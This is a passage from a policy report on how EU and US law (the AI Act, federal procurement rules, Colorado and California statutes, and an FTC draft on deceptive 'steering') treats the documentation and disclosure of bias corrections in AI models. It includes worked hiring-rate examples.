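- the developer records why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough

The required reasons go into the general records of data use that organisations keep under data protection law, which data protection authorities can inspect. They explain why the developer needed to know people's race. They don't have to include the target of the correction, the change the developer made or whether it worked.

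Two of the safeguards also make a correction harder to check later. Once the developer deletes the data, nobody can repeat the original test, and a team that updates the model may have to collect data on race again. The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out giving the data to an outside auditor. Both safeguards protect people from misuse of sensitive information, so the practical solution is probably to keep detailed totals for each group, which don't identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

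The old rule covered only developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers and developers of other systems and models, if the bias they are looking for is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from using a public service. According to the recitals, the permission should apply before the high-risk duties do, so that developers can find and correct biases while they prepare for them.

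Article 4a extends the permission to these other organisations, but it specifies that this extension "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. The developer of an ordinary image generator may now use data on race to look for bias if it meets the conditions, but Article 4a doesn't require it to look. If the developer finds a bias without using such data and corrects it by changing a prompt, Article 4a doesn't require a record.

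### The public summary of training data

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, based on an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers the size, type and sources of the data, and the steps the developer took to respect copyright holders' objections and remove illegal content, but it has no question about bias corrections.

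A few questions in the template come close to covering bias corrections. One is about the demographic characteristics of the data, but developers need to answer it only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to describe. Developers must also disclose whether they trained on synthetic data and which models produced it. A company that generated thousands of biographies of female engineers would have to disclose that it used synthetic text, but not that it wanted to change how the model portrays women. The synthetic data section also excludes using AI to "clean or enrich" existing data, so it might not cover using a language model to swap "he" for "she".

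The summary would record little of how OpenAI corrected DALL·E 2's training data. OpenAI used hundreds of millions of images, so it would tick the box for between one million and one billion. The question about removing illegal content wouldn't cover most of what its filters removed, since violent and sexual pictures are often legal. The template doesn't require the exact mix of data, so OpenAI could leave out the extra weight it gave to some images. A reader would not learn that the filters had made images of women rarer or that OpenAI had tried to reverse this.

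This fits poorly with one of the summary's stated purposes. The Commission hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of its training data and take steps against discrimination where appropriate. To do that well, they would need to know what the original developer had already changed. Otherwise, they might correct for the same bias again and overshoot. The template does have an optional space for other data processing relevant to people's legal rights, where a developer could describe a correction.

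The Commission deliberately limited the detail to protect trade secrets, including how companies curate their data. The Act also requires confidential documentation for general-purpose models, and Annex XI lists methods for detecting identifiable biases among its contents. Regulators may therefore learn things about a correction that the public doesn't.

The public duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but early compliance was weak. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

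### Federal purchasing in the United States

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

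A correction that produced false history, as Gemini's did, would clearly conflict with the first principle. It is less clear how the second applies to a model that aims for equal numbers of male and female engineers in its stories. One agency might see this target as an ideological judgment and another as a way to avoid a stereotype. The order's exception for accessible judgments gives sellers a reason to disclose the target, since a correction that users can easily read about is easier to defend than a hidden one.

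The budget office's memorandum M-26-04 turns the principles into paperwork. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructs agencies to request at least four things from any company that offers a language model:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

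Of these, only the card is likely to mention a correction, and recent cards contain little information about bias. Vought notes that companies seldom produce all three kinds of card.

An agency can request more if its planned use calls for it, for example if the public will talk to the model directly. It may request the system's standing instructions, an account of training that affects factual accuracy, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the company's bias tests. If the seller didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask what fine-tuning, filters or instructions the seller added. This enhanced level comes closer to a record of a correction than the EU's public summary does.

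Another item on the list covers changes that a company made to comply with rules from governments other than the US federal government, including the European Union and American states. A developer that corrects a hiring model to satisfy Article 10 might have to describe the correction to a federal agency checking whether the model is neutral. Article 10 is mainly about bias that a developer failed to correct, while the order is about judgments that a developer added. The same record could serve both purposes if it includes the target and the results for each group.

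The memorandum has several limits. Agencies should, where practicable, avoid requiring companies to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. Many agencies buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the original developer is willing to share. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to them. Agencies should apply the guidance to image generators where practicable. This is a looser rule than the one for chatbots, although the best-known disputes over corrections involved image generators.

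The requirements apply to new solicitations and orders after 11 December 2025, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and can end a contract if the company refuses to fix a violation. But the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish what they receive or reveal which of them requested the enhanced level, so outsiders have little basis for judging how agencies applied it during 2026. Unless the budget office extends it, the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after the EU's first high-risk duties begin.

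### Colorado's old and new laws

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. The law aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), developers would have had to give deployers documentation of testing, data governance and risks. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, also lists summaries of training data, known risks of discrimination and a public inventory of uses. A developer that had corrected a bias would have found it hard to describe its testing and data governance fully without mentioning the correction.

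The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Companies objected to its cost and complexity, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, though a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against the first law could delay it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the earlier requirements for risk management and impact assessments. It instead requires notices to the people affected and gives them the right to request a human review.

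Under the new law, developers must still give documentation to the businesses that use their tools. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act, lists intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use and human review. The list does not include a record of corrections, so a developer could give "past job applications" as its category of data without mentioning that it had relabelled some of them.

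Corrections are more likely to appear in the notices that developers must send when they change a product. Lowenstein Sandler says these notices cover material updates and changes that affect a tool's limitations or how it reduces risks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a material update as one likely to have a significant effect on outputs or performance relevant to the tool's intended use. The definition includes changes to a model's parameters and default settings. It comes from the version that the Senate amended on 6 May, before the House made further changes.

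Suppose a hiring tool trained on the invented record selects 25% of women, and its developer reweighs the data so that a new version selects 40%. The change would almost certainly count as a material update, so the developer would have to notify employers that use the tool. However, the Senate's text does not specify that the notice must include the target or the hiring rates for each group. If the developer made the same correction before selling the first copy, there would be no update to report.

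For at least three years, developers and deployers must keep records that demonstrate compliance. In the Senate's text, a developer's records include version numbers and lists of changes, which could help an investigator determine when a correction took effect. The state's attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

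Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the deployer must explain to them in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then request information such as the tool's name and the types of personal data it used. The Senate's text doesn't require the deployer to mention bias corrections, and companies can withhold trade secrets.

### California's public summaries

California's AB 2013 comes closest to requiring developers to explain publicly how they shaped their data. It applies to generative AI available to people in California, including free products and anything released since the start of 2022. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article from late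 November. One topic is whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why.

The reason for a correction matters because other rules tend to leave it out. A developer that swapped male and female words in its training text would have processed the data, and the reason would be to reduce a gender imbalance. Whether the law covers weights is less certain, because they leave the dataset itself unchanged. The law doesn't cover standing instructions or rewritten prompts, since they aren't training data.

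A high-level reason may also be too vague to help. A company could write that it filtered its data "to improve quality and safety" without mentioning that the filters made women rarer in the data. OpenAI's summary describes the data for its systems in broad groups, such as public material and information from users, so a reader can't easily tell which model a particular change affected. The law sets no penalties of its own, though California could probably use its general law against unfair competition to punish a company that publishes nothing or too little.

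xAI sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making the company reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial list of sources, in its view, could show rivals what data to collect.

California replies that the summaries are ordinary product information, which states have more freedom to require. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument that the summaries help consumers choose between models. The state also argues that they help people judge where a system's biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University,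 filed a brief in support of transparency, which its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard arguments in xAI's appeal on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply.

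The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but the court's reasoning could affect any later law on bias corrections. If the judges decide that a state can't require even a broad account of training data, a law requiring companies to publish their correction targets would be very hard to defend. A win for California would leave unsettled how much information a state can require. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends.

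## Whether an undisclosed correction deceives users

The California case is about how much a state can make developers disclose. A second American dispute, which began in Colorado, is about whether a company deceives its users if it corrects a bias without telling them. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, proposed treating some such corrections as deceptive.

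### The suit over Colorado's law

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which he signed on 11 December 2025 as Executive Order 14365, President Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". According to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the FTC had to determine whether laws that force companies to build diversity, equity and inclusion into their models make those companies break federal law. The order's wording implies that a model's outputs are truthful until a state intervenes, but a model trained on biased data may have been wrong from the start.

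On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to stop Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, from taking effect that June. It argued that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* reports that xAI also accused Colorado of imposing its political preferences.

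The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It relied on the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which restricts when states can treat people differently. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department alleged the law compelled developers to discriminate by characteristics such as race and sex, and also allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. The second allegation concerned an exemption, quoted in the department's announcement, for algorithms designed to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

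The law changed before the court could rule on these claims. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might replace the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the judge protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a decision on xAI's request to block the law. Colorado adopted the replacement on 14 May. Shortly before that, the Rocky Mountain Voice expected the constitutional questions to carry over to the new law even though the challenged provisions would disappear. Under the parties' agreement, xAI has 28 days after Colorado finishes its detailed rules to ask for an injunction.

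The executive order also led to the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency proposed on 1 July. Comments closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists no later step, and the statement appears to remain a draft. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts it with the agency's earlier AI work, which mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

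### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. The draft applies this test to AI in four steps:

1. Users expect the most accurate answer that the system can give.
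2. A company that steers the system towards an undisclosed aim departs from that expectation.
3. The departure matters to users.
4. A prominent disclosure changes what users expect, so it can prevent the deception.

The FTC bases the first step mainly on advertising. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) quotes the agency's central claim that companies have promised, openly or by implication, to aim for "the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. The FTC's evidence includes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The agency also says that users accept answers unchecked more than 90% of the time.

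The second step requires distinguishing steering from ordinary error. The FTC sets aside hallucinations, which are false statements caused by the technology's limits. A wrong answer therefore counts as steering only if it results from how the company designed the system. Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers are hard to classify because Google tuned the system deliberately but didn't intend the false history.

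The FTC also accepts that AI systems pursue several aims at once, often in ways users expect. It exempts limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. It admits in a footnote that the line around bias is hard to draw, but says a system that must "prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else" crosses it. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort facts in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices".

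For the third step, the FTC presumes that the difference is material. For the fourth, it requires disclosures as "persistent and prominent" as the impression they correct, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarises the requirement as disclosing repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that the system puts certain aims ahead of what users request or expect. OpenAI announced publicly in 2022 that DALL·E 2's images would reflect the diversity of the world's population, but this would probably not have met the FTC's standard, because someone using the product later had no reason to know about the announcement.

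The FTC names equity as an aim that companies might hide, predicting that a company might "suppress accuracy" in favour of "so-called 'equity'" to avoid liability under Colorado's law. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC describes that law as requiring companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts. A disparate impact is a disadvantage that a practice causes one group even if nobody intended it, and a selection-rate gap is a common sign of one. The FTC's description seems to fit the repealed law better than its replacement, which relies mainly on notices, records and human review.

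The FTC argues that steering may deceive consumers even if a company does it to comply with a state law (reproduced in Compliance Alliance, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) went further and described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted", or overridden, to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

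### Objections to the agency's authority

The claim to override state law is the weakest part of the draft. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) points out that Congress tried and failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, and argues that an agency can't achieve the same result with a policy statement. The ACLU (2026) adds that courts look for a real conflict between two specific laws, where a company can't obey both or the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

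Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, accepts much of the draft but finds no such conflict. By the FTC's own account, a company deceives users when what it tells them doesn't match what its system does. A company could therefore correct its model to satisfy Colorado and tell users that it had done so. This reply seems decisive unless a state forbids companies to disclose their corrections, which Colorado doesn't.

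Other objections concern free speech. In *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), the technology think tank argues that the FTC may police advertising but not the content a company publishes, which includes most chatbot answers. It notes that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the agency would have had to judge the news itself. It also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that governments may not "un-bias" the mix of speech on social media.

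The ACLU makes a similar argument, but only for outputs that are speech. It treats a model that writes satire differently from one that screens job applicants, because choosing whom to hire is conduct. The free-speech objection is therefore more persuasive for an image generator than for a hiring tool. Sayyed notes that *Moody* left open how the First Amendment applies to training an AI model.

TechFreedom objects to the disclosure too. It reads the draft as requiring companies to tell users that their systems are not designed to give the best answer, when the companies chose those designs because they believed the answers would be better. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and Sayyed recommends protecting any company that gives an accurate, factual description. A developer could describe a correction target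 that way by telling users that half of the people in its pictures will be women when the prompt doesn't specify sex, without conceding that this is biased or that another share would be better.

### Objections to its idea of accuracy

Deception requires a false belief, and the FTC has little evidence about what users believe. Sayyed, like Szóka and colleagues, regards many of the slogans as puffery, vague boasting that the law doesn't treat as a promise. The figure of more than 90% of users not checking answers comes from a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues observe that the others may have been busy or lazy. People who don't check an answer may trust it, but that doesn't show whether they think the developer balanced accuracy against other aims.

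The evidence that companies secretly distort facts is no better. Sayyed traces it to one Fox News story about an Anthropic employee's remarks, and suggests that the FTC investigate what companies promise, what users expect and whether the steering happens.

Many requests also have no single most accurate answer. A picture of a doctor, for example, can correctly show a man or a woman. Sayyed's examples are marriage advice and a draft of a persuasive essay. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to things people can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues more broadly that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

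Sayyed's objection that the draft is selective is harder to answer. When a model refuses a request on undisclosed safety grounds, the user also fails to get what they wanted, yet the FTC exempts some refusals, and its examples of wrongful steering all concern equity or left-wing ideology. He proposes that, whatever the hidden aim, the FTC should act only if evidence shows that users expected something specific and that the difference was material. The same rule would cover xAI's own changes to Grok, and the question would be whether users knew about them. News From The States cites a New York Times report that Elon Musk had repeatedly intervened in public to adjust Grok for users who wanted more right-wing content.

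### Objections to its account of discrimination law

The ACLU and EPIC reject the assumption that obeying discrimination law makes a model's outputs less truthful. The ACLU argues that discrimination in hiring, lending or housing is illegal conduct, so a law against it doesn't suppress true speech. It cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court allowed a disparate impact claim to proceed against the maker of an applicant-screening tool. The plaintiff had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used the tool.

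Both organisations use user expectations to argue against the FTC. EPIC argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to follow the law, including civil rights law, so compliance can't surprise anyone. It cites a July 2026 poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. The ACLU cites a British survey in which 91% of adults thought that developers and users of AI should treat people fairly. But a deception case depends on what people think they are getting, and these polls measure what they want. Someone might support compulsory testing because they suspect that current systems discriminate.

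An employer who buys a hiring tool may also expect something different from the applicants it scores. The employer may expect the ranking that best predicts performance, while an applicant may expect one that ignores sex, so a correction can meet one expectation but not the other. The ACLU notes that the FTC has long counted people subject to a practice, including workers, as consumers.

On accuracy, the ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That overstates the FTC's draft, which concerns undisclosed aims that users don't expect. But the FTC does treat equity and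 accuracy as competing goals. It presented the matter differently in April 2024, when it joined the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*, which warned that unrepresentative data and historical bias can skew a system's results.

### Three corrections compared

Whether a correction makes outputs more accurate depends on what it changes and what the user wanted to know. The FTC's argument can therefore lead to different conclusions for different corrections, as three examples show.

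The first is OpenAI's use of weights to restore the balance of images that its safety filters had changed. Suppose that the original captions mentioned 40 women for every 60 men. The filters cut mentions of women by 14% and of men by 6%, which would lower the women's share to about 38%. The weights bring it back to 40%. If women make up 40% of the corresponding group in real life, the correction makes the model more accurate. If they make up 38%, the filters had accidentally made the model more accurate, and the correction undoes that. OpenAI was restoring the balance of its own data, which would match the real world only by chance.

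Under the FTC's reasoning, the filters are more likely than the weights to count as steering. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images for safety, but such images are often legal, so the exemption for unprotected content might not cover the decision. The weights only corrected a side effect of the filters. It would be odd to require a prominent notice about the weights but not about the filters that made them necessary.

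The second correction replaces the label in the hospital program that used medical costs to measure illness. This clearly improves accuracy if the hospital wants to find its sickest patients, because the old scores understated how ill Black patients were and a better label removed most of that bias. A hospital that wanted a budget forecast could reasonably object, since the new model might predict bills less well. The developer may have wanted racial equity, but that shouldn't count against the correction. The FTC maintains that a good motive doesn't excuse a misleading output, and by the same logic an accurate output can't become misleading because the agency dislikes the motive behind it.

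The third correction raises women's scores in a hiring tool until the firm hires half of them, the same rate as for men. The table shows its effect on the two versions of the invented hiring record. In the original version, the firm had rejected qualified women. In the changed version, it made errors at the same rates for both sexes, but fewer women were qualified. A decision is correct if the firm hires a qualified woman or rejects an unqualified one.

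| | Women hired before | Correct decisions before | Women hired after | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 women qualified | 10 | 75% | 20 | 90% |
| 10 of 40 women qualified | 12 | 90% | 20 | 75% at most |

The first row assumes that, after the correction, the firm judges women as accurately as it judges men. The target is the same in both rows, but the correction removes 15 points' worth of wrong decisions in the first and adds at least as many in the second. The FTC's argument is persuasive in the second row, because an employer who bought the tool to find qualified people would be relying on scores that partly serve another aim, and would want to know. If a developer can't tell which row describes its data, perhaps because nobody trusts the record of who was qualified, it can't honestly promise that the correction improves accuracy, but it can still disclose the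 target.

The Justice Department's first equal-protection allegation also best fits this third correction, which raises a woman's score only because she is a woman. A new medical label doesn't treat any patient differently because of race, and weighting training images doesn't decide anything about a particular person. Disclosing the hiring correction may not be enough to make it lawful. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars American employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex, and a court might apply that ban to a tool that scores applicants.

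### Leaving a known bias in place

If users are entitled to expect the most accurate answer, a company can also fail to meet that expectation by leaving its model alone. Suppose the seller of the hospital program learned that it was underrating Black patients' needs, but kept using costs as the label and told hospitals that the scores identified the sickest patients. The seller would have designed the system for a purpose its customers didn't expect, the difference would affect who received care, and no disclosure would have corrected their misunderstanding. The seller couldn't blame the limits of the technology, because a better label was available. This would deceive hospitals at least as clearly as an undisclosed correction would.

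Even critics who object to the FTC on free-speech grounds might accept a case like this. Szóka and colleagues oppose the agency judging whether a chatbot is fair, but they acknowledge that it has successfully challenged health claims that can be checked. They cite a 1967 case against the publisher Rodale Press, which had advertised a health encyclopedia as containing the answer to any health problem. They suggest that similar claims about an AI service could support a deception case today.

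The answer is less clear for a bias that nobody chose. A résumé model may pick up a preference for men from its training data, which starts out as an error under the FTC's distinction. Once the developer has measured the preference and decided to sell the model anyway, the result is harder to describe as a mere limit of the technology. If the developer also advertises the tool as fair, it makes a specific claim it knows is false. Otherwise, the case depends on whether employers and applicants assume that someone has checked for bias, and the FTC would need evidence of that assumption, as it does for corrections.

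A company can also violate Section 5 without deceiving anyone. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. EPIC argues that algorithmic discrimination meets this test, since rejected applicants rarely choose the software that screens them. It points to the FTC's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers in particular. The agency faulted Rite Aid for failing to test or monitor the accuracy of the matches. The 2026 draft contains no position on unfairness.

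No developer could prominently warn users about every small bias it knows of or every correction it makes. The duties to disclose biases and corrections both cover only material differences. A hospital would want to know that a program underrates the needs of its Black patients, and an employer would want to know that a tool raises women's scores to reach a fixed hiring rate. But few users of an image generator would choose a different product because its developer had restored two percentage points to women's share of the training captions.

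## The case for and against documenting corrections

Deception law at most requires a company to tell users about corrections that affect their choices. It does little for the engineers, business customers and auditors who also need to know what a developer changed. A written record could help them, and several common objections to documentation apply only to disclosure.

### Checking corrections and tracing errors

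Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets partly to help other people reproduce results, and partly because they expected better-informed developers to choose more suitable data and build less biased systems. Partnership on AI adds that documentation helps a company's staff find out where a dataset or model went wrong.

Suppose a chatbot has three corrections: weights on its training data, a round of preference training and a standing instruction. Users complain that it now describes every nurse as a man. Each correction can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. An engineer who knows about all three can plan which combinations to test, starting by removing the instruction because that takes only minutes. An engineer who knows only about the instruction can test the chatbot with and without it. If neither version fixes the problem, the obvious next step is to add a fourth correction.

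A good record doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the correction. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 free software tools for finding or reducing bias and found that only 32% were still maintained. An unmaintained tool can work for years, but it may eventually stop running on current systems. Developers should therefore store a copy of the code with the record instead of only naming the tool.

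### When two developers correct the same bias

If two developers don't know about each other's corrections, they may correct the same bias twice. Suppose a supplier sells the invented hiring record to a company that makes hiring software. The company reweighs the record with the standard weights (0.8 for hired men, 1.2 for rejected men, 1.6 for hired women and 0.8 for rejected women) and saves them in its training code. A year later, the supplier fixes the same problem by resampling the record, which then contains 24 hired men, 36 rejected men, 16 hired women and 24 rejected women. The supplier sends out the new version as a routine update, and the company trains on it with the old weights.

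The hired men now count as 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 and the rejected men as 36 × 1.2 = 43.2, so the men's hiring rate is 19.2 ÷ 62.4, or 31%. The same calculation for women gives 25.6 ÷ 44.8, or 57%.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 50% | 25% | 25 points in men's favour |
| Supplier's correction alone | 40% | 40% | None |
| Software company's correction alone | 40% | 40% | None |
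| Both corrections | 31% | 57% | 26 points in women's favour |

Each correction meets its target exactly, but together they reverse the original bias. The software company should have tested its model, which would have revealed the reversal but not its cause. The company might then add another correction that favours men and cancels its old weights. The rates would be equal again until the supplier withdrew its own correction, and then the original 25-point gap would return.

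The software company could also accidentally undo the supplier's work by deleting duplicate records, as developers often do. The supplier had copied the records of six rejected men and six hired women. Without those copies, the hiring rates in the unweighted data are 44% for men and 29% for women, so more than half of the original gap returns. One sentence in the supplier's release notes would prevent both mistakes.

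In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on. Developers often train such models on another model's outputs or on its judgments of which answers are better, but they rarely disclose this in a standard way. A company that builds on one of these models then can't tell which habits its own model inherited. Chae and colleagues call the missing information a "hidden heritage problem". They don't report a case in which two bias corrections accumulated, so how often this happens is unknown.

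### Contesting the target

A record also lets people outside the company dispute its choice of fairness target. *Beyond Debiasing*, a report by Balayn and Gürses for the campaign network European Digital Rights, argues that relying on technical corrections lets companies, rather than lawmakers, decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. A women's organisation might want equal selection rates where the company chose equal error rates, and some rejected men might want the reverse, but neither can object to a choice they don't know about.

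Knowing the target doesn't give people the power to change it, though. Balayn and Gürses therefore want affected people to be able to trigger audits, including independent ones. A record would make an audit quicker and more precise, since the auditor could read the company's stated aim instead of guessing it from the results. If people have no right to an audit or other way to pressure the company, publishing the target may only tell them what they have to put up with.

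### Lawsuits and employment law

Company lawyers have good reason to worry about written records, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Partnership on AI warns that a company might have to hand over its notes on how it made decisions about a dataset, and calls for more research on the legal consequences.

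A record of a correction can help people sue the same company for opposite reasons. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool writes that the first version selected 25% of women and 50% of men, and that engineers then changed twelve labels to bring both rates to 40%. A woman rejected by the first version could use the note to show that the company knew about the gap, while a man rejected by the second could use it to show that the company changed the tool because of sex.

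The man could rely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race or sex. It also protects men and white people, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court ruled that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. A Title VII claim is separate from the equal-protection argument against Colorado, which concerned what a state may do.

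The closest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination. The city could have justified it only with a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable to the minority candidates. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to every group while designing a test, before anyone takes it.

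Replacing a faulty label before a tool scores any applicants looks like designing a test, while raising women's scores afterwards looks like changing the results. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is a further obstacle to raising scores. Relabelling past decisions to reach equal hiring rates is harder to classify, because the developer does it before anyone applies but aims at a fixed outcome. Neither *Ricci* nor *Ames* dealt with training data, so a developer can't be sure how a court would treat it.

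Keeping no record is a poor defence, because the other side can still demand emails and code and question the engineers. A company that destroys documents once it expects a lawsuit can also face penalties. *Ricci* is another reason to document corrections, because a company that needs strong evidence of the original bias will want to show what it knew at the time. Partnership on AI points out that a clear account of a product's intended use can also protect its maker when a customer misuses it.

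The legal risk is greatest for a correction whose only purpose is to equalise hiring rates, and the record of such a correction contains little that would help the company in court. But the correction is as much a legal problem as the record of it, so a developer that wouldn't want a judge to read its reasons should get legal advice before making the change.

### Trade secrets, gaming and political attack

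According to Miceli and colleagues, companies that commission datasets often regard the information that belongs in the documentation as a corporate secret. Disclosing data sources, filter settings and code could save a competitor months of work, but disclosing the correction's target and the results for each group would save it very little. OpenAI published even the formula it used to weight DALL·E 2's training images.

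Publishing some details of a correction could help people cheat. For example, a hiring tool might guess applicants' sex from their résumés and raise the scores of those it takes for women. If the developer published the clues the tool uses, a man could mention volunteering at a women's chess club to raise his score. Knowing only that the target is equal selection rates wouldn't help him. Developers can also cheat by tuning a model to pass a test whose questions are public, which is a reason to publish the test's results but show the exact questions only to auditors. Balayn and Gürses include gaming the audit among the problems of relying on companies to correct themselves.

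Partnership on AI also raises a privacy concern. A detailed breakdown of a small dataset could identify the people in it, and too much information about the workers who labelled the data could identify those workers.

Political attack is harder to guard against. If a company announces that half of the engineers in its pictures will be women, opponents can quote the announcement against it, whether or not the target is justified. The company can avoid this by dropping the correction, but then the people it would have helped lose out. Secrecy protects a company only until someone notices the correction. Users found the words that OpenAI was adding to DALL·E 2 prompts, and Google had to explain Gemini's tuning during an outcry. But few outsiders would ever detect weights on training data, so publishing that kind of correction does add risk.

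There is little evidence on how often fear of criticism stops developers from making a useful correction. Coverage of bias in OpenAI's image-generator cards has shrunk, which could reflect political caution, but could equally reflect less work on bias or a change in what the company includes in them.

### The cost to small developers

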